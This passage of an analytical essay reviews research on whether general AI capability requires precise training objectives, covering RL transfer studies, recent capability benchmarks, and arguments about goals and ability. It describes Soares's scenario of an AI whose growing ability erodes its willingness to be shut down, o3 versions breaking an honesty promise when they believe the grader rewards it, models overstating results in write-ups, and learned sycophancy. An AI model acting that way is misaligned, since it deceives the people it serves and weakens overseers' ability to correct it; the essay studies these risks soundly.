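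Vamplew and colleagues' point about new tasks bears more directly on premise 3. An agent that sees only its total reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change. If it receives speed and safety as separate numbers, it can learn about both and adjust almost immediately. They note that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, although evolution selects only for reproduction. They accept that a single reward can produce knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it can produce the full range of human language or the ability to take on new tasks.

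This objection is about how many objectives there are, not how exact they are, since speed and safety could each have a definite rule. It suggests that general ability might come from many sharply specified objectives.

### A great variety of exact games

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes AlphaZero's need to train separately for each game as a limitation to overcome. To address it, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, objects and multiplayer games. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the final agents trained there failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks they had not practised, and people could not do those tasks either.

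*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes testing an agent on capture the flag, one of several games it had never practised, after it had trained on 700,000 others. Cubes served as the flags, and an agent earned reward when its own cube and its opponent's were both on its base. The tested agent found the opponent's cube and carried it back to its own base.

An agent might become general because its objectives are loose, or because it pursues a great variety of sharply specified ones. XLand helps to separate these two explanations. Every XLand game had a definite rule for when the agent earned reward, so the agent's breadth came from the variety of games. The choice of which games to practise was less sharply specified. The program generated new games in response to the agent's behaviour, but no definite rule identifies the game that will teach an agent most, just as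 none identifies the most useful problem for Absolute Zero's proposer to write.

DeepMind's later agent AdA shows that exact rewards can also train the ability to learn. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the agent can attempt the same task several times. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Some of the world's rules may be hidden, so the agent scores better if it uses early attempts to find out how the world works.

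Neither experiment trained a comparison group on vague goals, so they show that variety can be enough but not that vague goals would fail. All the worlds were also built from similar parts, such as cubes and ramps, and an agent that can play any game with those parts still cannot write a letter. The wider claim therefore needs a test on language models.

### What practice at mathematics does to other skills

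In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems alone, with a reward for correct answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma, each on 48,000 problems from the same source. Each entry below gives the score before and after training.

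| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
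| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers well. Their most impressive gain, in planning, is doubtful because they scored the untrained model at 10.7 on ACPBench, while Cheng and colleagues scored the same model at 54.3. Most of the gain probably reflects how each team ran the test. The low starting scores on CoQA may also be due more to the form of the answers than to poor reading.

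The gains in programming and science are more convincing because both teams found them in Qwen from nearly identical starting points. But in the later study, Qwen got worse at using tools and following instructions, and it refused fewer harmful requests. Gemma got better at using tools but worse at science and planning. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with code but made it even worse at using tools and following instructions.

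The training method also matters. When Huan and colleagues trained Qwen on a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems, it did almost as well on AIME, scoring 52.0, but its instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3.

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating an answer as two choices. The model first picks a strategy z, such as searching every case or simplifying the problem algebraically, and then carries it out. They prove, for a simplified model, that training changes the choice of strategy on a new task x′ according to

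π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × Π [π_after(z | xᵢ) / π_before(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

where the product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and cᵢ measures how much each resembles the new task. Suppose the model initially chooses equally between algebra and exhaustive search. Practice on one problem raises its use of algebra there to 90%. On a new task with c = 0.5, its use of algebra rises to 75%. If algebra works on the new task, the model has improved without practising it. If only exhaustive search works, the model's chance of choosing a workable strategy has halved.

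The Qwen model's answers fit this account. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The account also explains why transfer can be negative even when the reward is exact, because a reward for correct mathematics gives no information about which strategies other tasks need.

Fields that depend on specialised knowledge seem to benefit least, which is unsurprising, since practising algebra doesn't teach a model facts about contract law. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions they had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the fields a model had practised and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. Models that had practised mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on a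 group of tests that included law, finance and medicine.

The models behind these averages varied a lot. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their fields, but eight also got worse within them, so some of the training was poor. Hu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one field at a time. Training on mathematics improved its performance on code but lowered its average outside mathematics by 1.81 points. The same training raised that average by 1.41 points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

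### Training on conversation and testing on mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training problems and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 5,000 prompts, each drawn from competition mathematics, a mixture of mostly scientific subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never saw the correct answer.

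| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mixed subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

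Training on mathematics with an exact reward improved chat performance 45% as much as training on chat directly. This is substantial transfer from a checkable task to an open-ended one, but more training of the same kind did not increase it. A similar model trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers scored only 30.3 on chat.

A model trained only on conversation, with a loose objective, also improved at mathematics, nearly as much as one trained on mathematics with an answer key. The latter scored slightly higher on the hardest competition problems, 14.3 against 11.7. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, so better formatting cannot explain the gains.

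Both kinds of training probably brought out ability that the model already had from pretraining, as many different rewards did in the experiments on random rewards and majority votes. The reward model may also have learned to recognise sound reasoning from its preference data. A language model judged the chat answers, and such judges can be fooled, but chat training still led on a second test that adjusted for length and formatting.

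These studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how far skill carries over in leading models. At the sizes tested, the results contradict premise 3 for related skills but support it for specialised knowledge and for the last part of the improvement in open-ended work.

### The evidence of late 2026

Measurements of the leading systems give a different kind of evidence, because outsiders don't know what those systems practised.

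OpenAI's models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, a day after finding it. It also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted that proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, complained that it did not properly credit the human work it built on, something a proof checker can't assess.

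The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

AI looks less advanced at research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The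 agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. The models had 2 to 12 hours per task to improve a working but poor solution, and a program scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. The best model averaged 0.739. Li and colleagues then used language models to judge whether each model's best solution to each task contained a new method, and found that only three of the 252 solutions did.

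| Evidence | What determines success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proofs | A proof checker | Major open problems solved |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Mostly tasks with clear answers | Improvement about twice as fast as before |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators' comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
| Epoch AI's test | Measured gain from a new training method | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
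| Kirgis and colleagues | The original researchers' judgment | Both results rejected |
| Li and colleagues | A program for the score, model judges for novelty | Best average 0.739; 3 of 252 solutions novel |

Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern, because the proofs are far harder than most freelance projects. Length alone does not either, since a long proof and a long research project had opposite outcomes. Vagueness might explain why the researchers rejected the agents' work in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but it fits two other results badly. Scores on freelance work rose sixteenfold even though it has no definite rule for quality, and both models did poorly on Epoch AI's task despite its exact measure of success.

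The time and money each check takes seem to matter more. A proof checker can reject a bad step almost at once, so a model can try thousands of ideas that fail. To test a training method, the model has to train something, which takes much longer and costs money. Wei's "verifier's law" includes the speed of checking among its conditions, so these results fit it better than they fit a simple division into exact and vague tasks. Familiarity may matter too, because a freelance project usually resembles work that many people have done before, while a new training method by definition does not.

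The six pieces of evidence for this explanation concern different models. OpenAI's proofs came from its own models, Epoch AI tested an older Claude model than the one with the best freelance score, and Li and colleagues finished their tests in July 2026. The agents in that last study may have produced few new methods because they earned points for results and none for novelty. They also had 12 hours, and few engineers would invent a method in that time if a known one worked.

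### A growing gap or a delay

Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects are felt. Motwani and colleagues also report that the gap has widened as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has grown, and cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended.

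The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen even when performance on both improves rapidly. If success on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 95% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 5% to 40%, the gap grows from 45 points to 55, although open-ended performance has improved eightfold. Open-ended performance would have to improve slowly in absolute terms for the gap to show that rapid gain requires exact objectives.

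Those who expect the gap to close argue that skills will transfer or that judges will improve. The stories that readers preferred in the study by Motwani and colleagues are one sign that judges can improve. Another comes from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which trains a reward to recognise expert writing. Models trained on this reward drifted away from human habits in sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons. Adding a second reward, computed by simple code from these surface features, reversed the drift without lowering the writing's scores on a rubric. The code corrected a fault that the learned reward had missed, although it could not check whether the argument was sound.

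In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan hold opposing expectations but agree on what evidence would distinguish their views. Cotra worries that companies could build a very general system almost entirely through practice on code, simulations and internal work. Narayanan thinks that AI agents will often have to learn from mistakes inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. He accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He also distinguishes tasks by how much harm errors do, since a flawed research summary does less harm than a flawed purchase. Cotra points out that outsiders can't measure transfer properly without knowing what a model was trained on.

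The Remote Labor Index illustrates her point. If Anthropic's model improved at freelance work without training on anything similar, its skill carried over from other kinds of task, and premise 3 is wrong. If it trained on similar projects with judged rewards, loose objectives produced a large gain in about a year, which is further evidence against premise 2. The "yes" side can offer a third explanation, which is that companies wrote exact checks for many parts of such work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites one supplier's account, in which an engineer spends about a week building a training environment to fix a single observed failure. Such progress would be rapid only while companies could keep building environments quickly.

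Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. Skill at mathematics carries over to programming and partly to conversation, while some other skills decline. It is unclear whether it also carries over to long, open-ended projects, and the answer depends on training data that companies keep private.

### Whether AI research is itself checkable

Even if skill transfers poorly between fields, an AI system that is good at AI research could improve the training of later systems in every field. The important question is then whether AI research has a precise enough objective.

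Some skill at checkable tasks does carry over. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) distinguish improvements in efficiency, which let a system do the same thing with less computing, from improvements in capability, which let it do something better or something new. Efficiency has a natural measure, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For image-recognition programs, this fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. Capability is harder to measure. ChatGPT was better at conversation than the model it came from, but it is unclear how to quantify that improvement.

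The argument for rapid gain holds if the measurable part grows fast enough. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Suppose doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many on the same hardware. Their work then more than doubles efficiency again, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Eth and Davidson think this could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, though the computing needed for experiments and the months that training takes would slow it down.

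More efficient training can also make models more broadly capable. If training costs half as much, a company can train a larger model on the same budget, and larger models tend to be better at many things. Research with an exact, narrow objective could therefore improve skills that nobody measured, even if none of the researcher's own skills transfer. This depends on pretraining, which builds skills that aren't specified in its objective.

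METR judges that AI help with research probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so part of this loop may already be operating. Other parts still look weak. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents reliably turned ideas into working code, but their main weakness was finding good directions early, even though every task had an exact score. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, which has no answer key, and METR found that models do this poorly.

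Reed argues that these weaknesses will keep automated research from producing general superintelligence quickly. He says systems become good at what they practise, and most valuable tasks have no record of practice to learn from. The internet contains plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but learning to write such advice does not teach a model to win. Simulations would not help enough, because an isolated data centre could not check them against reality, and some information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until people act. Automated researchers would then improve benchmark scores while real ability lagged behind. For example, he reports that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs.

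Reed's argument is persuasive for markets, politics and war, where success depends on how other people respond, but it is weaker as a general claim. The chat-trained model improved at mathematics it had not practised, and the XLand agents played games they had never seen. An automated researcher might also design systems that learn quickly once they reach the real world. Reed doubts that it could tell which designs were best without testing them on a varied set of real problems, but XLand and AdA suggest that a large range of invented problems can partly substitute for real ones.

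AI research can therefore drive rapid gain without an exact objective for every skill, at least while cheaper training keeps producing broadly better models. The field's measures are least reliable for skills that matter only outside the laboratory. The pace of improvement in those skills would depend on how quickly real use showed which gains were genuine, and adding automated researchers would not make a negotiation or a clinical trial much shorter.

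## Whether ability is learned separately from goals

Premises 1 to 3 concern the objectives people use in training. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well on those objectives, but many different goals could lead to the same behaviour, so training doesn't directly set the system's goals. If a system can become highly capable while its goals remain undetermined, rapid capability gain doesn't depend on anyone specifying those goals well. If ability and goals have to develop together, a badly specified goal should limit ability.

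### Why goals may lag behind ability

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that abilities can improve without goals becoming any closer to what designers intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes the argument, which has four steps:

1. Questions about what the world is like, how to find out, and which actions have which results have one right answer, or a small group of similar ones, whatever a system wants.
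2. A system that gets these questions wrong makes false predictions and bad plans. Its score falls, and training corrects the mistake. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back".
3. A great many goals are consistent in themselves, and no fact about the world contradicts any of them.
4. Training covers a limited range of situations. Two goals that produce the same behaviour in all of them earn the same score, even if they would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

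He concludes that once a system can handle situations very different from those in its training, its abilities will carry over to them better than its alignment (the match between its goals and the intended ones).

One delivery robot might aim to get parcels to customers, while another aims to get the confirmation button on each customer's door pressed. If both wrongly believe a bridge is open, both arrive late, and training corrects the belief in both. But during training, customers press the button only when a parcel has arrived, so both goals earn the same reward. The robots would behave differently once they discovered that they could press the button themselves.

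Training corrects some goals, since a robot that aimed to destroy parcels would score badly, and it leaves some false beliefs uncorrected, such as beliefs about streets the robots never visit. The difference between false beliefs and misdirected goals is clearer after training. In a new city, a robot with a bad map arrives late, which is a failure by its own standards, and it will fix the map if it is still learning. A robot that presses the button itself fails only by other people's standards. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning after people have stopped correcting them. It is weaker where results take a long time to appear, because a false belief about how to run a ten-year project could last as long as a misdirected goal.

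In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, compares general ability to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. He calls the system's goal a "free parameter", meaning that gaining general ability does not determine it.

He imagines a team that trains an AI in video games to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The AI then becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering. In this scenario, it still avoids dismissing bad outcomes as unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But its growing ability undermines its trained willingness to let people shut it down until that willingness disappears, because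 staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

Soares's prediction is hard to test early. He does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he expects most advance evidence to be of kinds people have already seen. Byrnes summarises an opposing view from Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, who point out that it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI could learn such preferences long before it could act on them. However, this shows only that an AI could know what people want, and Soares doubts that this knowledge would motivate it.

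Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can become highly capable when its designers fail to give it the goals they intended. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a system with vague goals can become highly capable. Training may not determine which goal a system acquires, but that goal could still be as exact as a paperclip maximizer's.

### Abilities and goals that take shape together

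Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, rejects what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the claim that giving a system abilities and giving it goals are independent processes. The better-known orthogonality thesis holds that a finished system could combine almost any level of ability with almost any goal. Someone can accept that thesis and still think that abilities and goals develop together in practice.

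Garfinkel says a system has a goal if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to achieve something. Systems develop through many small changes, such as edits to code, training updates or genetic mutations. If process orthogonality were true, we could sort these changes fairly cleanly into those that affect abilities and those that affect goals. Garfinkel thinks many changes affect both, and he gives four examples: a thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue, OpenAI Five and the human brain.

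In the simplest case, a thermostat, the link between the sensor and the heater provides both the ability to regulate temperature and the goal of doing so at the same time. But turning the dial from 18 to 22 degrees changes the target without changing the ability, so even here part of the goal is separate.

Deep Blue chose moves partly by scoring positions. Improving the scoring made it a stronger player and also made it more useful to describe it as trying to win. One critic replied that most of the progress came from faster computing, which would help with any goal. Garfinkel accepts that some advances are general but says each new system's goals and abilities still develop together. He also thinks adding a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code might make it try to lose, and that it would probably be fairly good at losing, though not as good as it had been at winning. This concession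 helps Yudkowsky's side, since a one-character change could reverse the goal and leave much of the ability in place.

OpenAI Five had no such obvious place to insert a minus sign and reverse its goal. Its skill and its tendency to pursue victory developed in the same network through the same updates. The critic pointed out that DeepMind had used one general learning method on many Atari games. That makes the method independent of the goal, but it doesn't show that the resulting abilities are. AlphaZero's method was also general, yet each of its trained networks could play only one game.

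The critic observed that people's values can differ greatly without an obvious difference in ability, and gave psychopaths as an extreme example. This supports the orthogonality thesis as a claim about fully formed minds, but as the critic later recognised, it provides little evidence about whether evolution produced values and abilities separately.

The critic's best objection is about goals that are only means to other goals. A chess program that learns to aim for control of the centre gains a goal and an ability at once, but its final goal is still to win. If Garfinkel's examples are mostly of this kind, they don't undermine Yudkowsky's argument, which is about final goals. Garfinkel replies that the distinction is often blurred, and that there may be no definite answer to which of his cat's goals are final.

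A cleaning robot illustrates why denying process orthogonality matters for rapid gain. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reducing visible dust, and it learns to sweep dust under the carpet and throw away dusty ornaments. They won't get a skilled cleaner until they specify "clean" better. If other work is similar, a system's useful abilities can't get far ahead of its designers' ability to specify what they want. Designers would also notice a badly specified goal early, because the system would be bad at its job.

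However, the example builds the right goal into its description of the skill. A robot that hides dust may be excellent at navigating, gripping and predicting where people look. Similarly, a poor specification stopped the boat-race program from racing well, but the program still learned to score more than human players by circling.

Engineers today could also start with a pretrained model, which has learned from text what dust is and why people keep ornaments. They would then need much less feedback to train it to apply that knowledge to cleaning. Pretraining is the clearest exception to Garfinkel's view, because it builds a lot of ability before later training gives a model most of its habits as an assistant. His view fits reinforcement learning better, where the same updates make a model more skilled and change what it tends to pursue.

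### Learning with an inner judge

Yudkowsky expects ability to outrun goals, which would probably require a system to keep learning in fields where nobody checks its work. Byrnes explains that this could happen if the system generates ideas, selects the better ones, and accumulates them so that new ideas build on old ones. A proof checker or the rules of a game can do the selecting, but only in a few fields.

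People can learn without such a check. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. Byrnes attributes this to "discernment", a sense of whether ideas are plausible, elegant and consistent with one another, which he compares to an internal loss function. Discernment also works outside mathematics, for example in law or military strategy.

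Pope describes the requirement as a gap between producing and judging, where a system that can tell its good outputs from its bad ones can reward itself for the good ones. Byrnes agrees but adds that judging also improves with practice, even when no correct answers are supplied. A judge that never improves, like the frozen one in the fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues, limits what the model it trains can learn.

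They also disagree about how much new data an AI would need. Pope suggests one of the few routes to sudden progress is for AI systems to gather new data very quickly, for example in bioengineering. Byrnes thinks discernment matters more, because an AI needs it to judge which data are worth collecting and what to conclude from them. In any science, he says, some people make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. The engineering tests by Li and colleagues give this some support, since the agents could run experiments easily but were weak at choosing a direction.

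Byrnes also considers a cynic's objection that people may have no real discernment in fields without quick checks, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, because these fields have made little progress in 50 years. He calls this too strong but sees some truth in it.

Discernment may be a loose objective, or a sharp one that nobody has written down. Some process in a mathematician's brain determines which ideas seem right, but that does not make the objective sharp, just as having a model score stories out of ten does not make "write a good story" sharp. Discernment does have a definite standard for consistency, since two claims that contradict each other cannot both be true, but it has none for elegance or importance, and good mathematicians disagree about those.

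Discernment is probably a loose guide that improves because occasional exact checks correct it. A mathematician pursues a promising idea for a month, runs into a contradiction, and trusts similar ideas less in future. AlphaZero's forecasts improved in much the same way, as the results of finished games corrected them. This would explain why discernment works so well in mathematics and less well in moral philosophy, where many positions remain after the inconsistent ones are ruled out. It would also make the locked-up mathematicians a poor example of learning with no exact standard.

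Byrnes restates Yudkowsky's argument in terms of discernment. A system can use experiments and consistency to check whether ideas are true and plans work, but it has no comparable way to check whether outcomes are good. As it learns, it discovers options that its training never covered, so its goals have to guide choices that nobody tested. Consistency may still correct goals a little, since people sometimes change their values when they notice that two of them conflict. But many different sets of goals are consistent, so a system can still settle on the wrong one.

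In his review, Byrnes judged that the public models of the time could not build up knowledge by selecting ideas. A model could reject a bad idea within one conversation but, unlike a person, could not then remove it from its permanent knowledge. Models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker can do the selecting. The evidence that models can judge ideas well without such a check is mixed. They can learn from their own judgments of stories, but METR found them worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

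In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on rewards it gave itself, with no criteria for scoring. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it chose a reward from 0 to 9, which was used to train it with GRPO. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, another wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to say that its answer deserved full marks.

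Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model was small. Most of the prompts had no right answer to correct it against, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger model would lack discernment in mathematics. It does illustrate the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, since nothing in these prompts favoured one self-description over another and the model drifted to many different ones.

### Models that follow the grader

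Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim at the reward process itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed:

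1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. One style, for example, builds a list in a single expression and the other uses a loop.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

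If R₁ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers this style, and R₂ the rate in the other copy, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because a model may otherwise assume they agree. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want it too, and adopted it. When the parties' preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

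Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, but their preferences between other parties changed little. In another test, a model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

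| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Δ, from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. But both sets of documents had the side effect of making the earlier version break fewer promises, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The trend across programming tasks also varied between evaluations.

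OpenAI has separately reported that reasoning about such features of a task, as opposed to the task itself, increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find an increase. Reinforcement learning with exact rewards therefore doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and it is unclear which aspects of o3's training caused the increase there.

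The o3 results give some support to both Garfinkel and Yudkowsky. Training meant to improve o3's abilities also changed what it tended to pursue, so the two did not develop separately. But the tendency it acquired was not the one its designers intended, and the model could keep improving because following the grader earns reward.

### Why varied training may favour general motives

A model can acquire tendencies that its reward doesn't specify. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a formula for this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which is also the source of the equation for natural selection given earlier. In their version, a trait of the model's answers, such as flattery, replaces the inherited trait, and the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability replaces the number of offspring.

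Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update makes each flattering answer 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, even if the reward measured only correctness.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for answering correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Doing the arithmetic correctly would have earned more reward, but with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time still beats guessing. The formula closely predicted how the model's tendency to copy grew.

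*Physics of RL* applies a similar argument to reward-seeking, using a simplified mathematical model. In the model, each attempt in a training environment uses either reasoning about the reward or skills specific to that environment. Each approach has its own starting level of success and improves with practice at its own rate, and practice in one environment can also help in others.

Suppose a company can run 100,000 training attempts. In a single environment, an AI can practise a specific trick on all of them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, it can practise each specific trick at most 100 times, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, on all 100,000. In the simplified model, reward-seeking wins if there are enough environments, provided that it starts with an advantage and that practising it carries over at least as well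 as practising specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments this takes.

The result depends heavily on these conditions. The model also assumes that improving at one way of doing a task never helps with the other, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. A reader of the analysis noted that arithmetic also works across many environments, though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general abilities as well as general motives, so the variety that made DeepMind's XLand agents more capable could also make other systems more inclined to follow their graders.

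Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, develops this into a formal account of how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. These tests provide stronger support than a simplified model alone, but they don't establish how strong the effect of variety is in the largest training runs.

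Reward is only one general target. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that training could reinforce for similar reasons, such as aiming for a high return on each action instead of a high reward for the whole episode. A test only for loyalty to the grader might miss some of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments. They identify salient features of the environment as a driver of what agents pursue there.

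Designers can influence these outcomes. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on more than 80% of over 50 outside evaluations, including some in fields they had not been trained on, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This is evidence that trained values are not always shallow. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on such evaluations if it recognised which behaviour scores well. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to these models would help to show whether the values themselves had carried over.

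A model that follows its grader can become skilled at many tasks without a fixed aim in any of them. It may use loops or avoid them, and keep promises or break them, depending on what it believes will earn reward. This behaviour may come from one definite goal, earning reward, or from a loose collection of habits that training happened to favour. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking only for a given range of tasks, because the same model might follow the grader when programming and the user when chatting.

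## Whether a highly capable system needs definite goals

The reward-seeking experiments do not show whether a skilled model pursues one definite goal or has only a loose collection of habits. According to Premise 4, a highly capable system must have definite goals of its own, so a system with only habits should stay weak. Testing this premise requires distinguishing the ways a goal can be vague, because some kinds of vagueness limit capability much more than others.

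### Three kinds of vague goal

Decision theorists describe a fully definite goal with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Imagine a system that plans holidays. Its goals could be vague in three ways:

- Its preferences could be incomplete, so that it does not rank some options. It prefers a cheap week in the mountains to the same week at a higher price, but it has no ranking between the mountains and the sea. This differs from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a €10 discount on the mountains would make the mountains better, but here the discount settles nothing.
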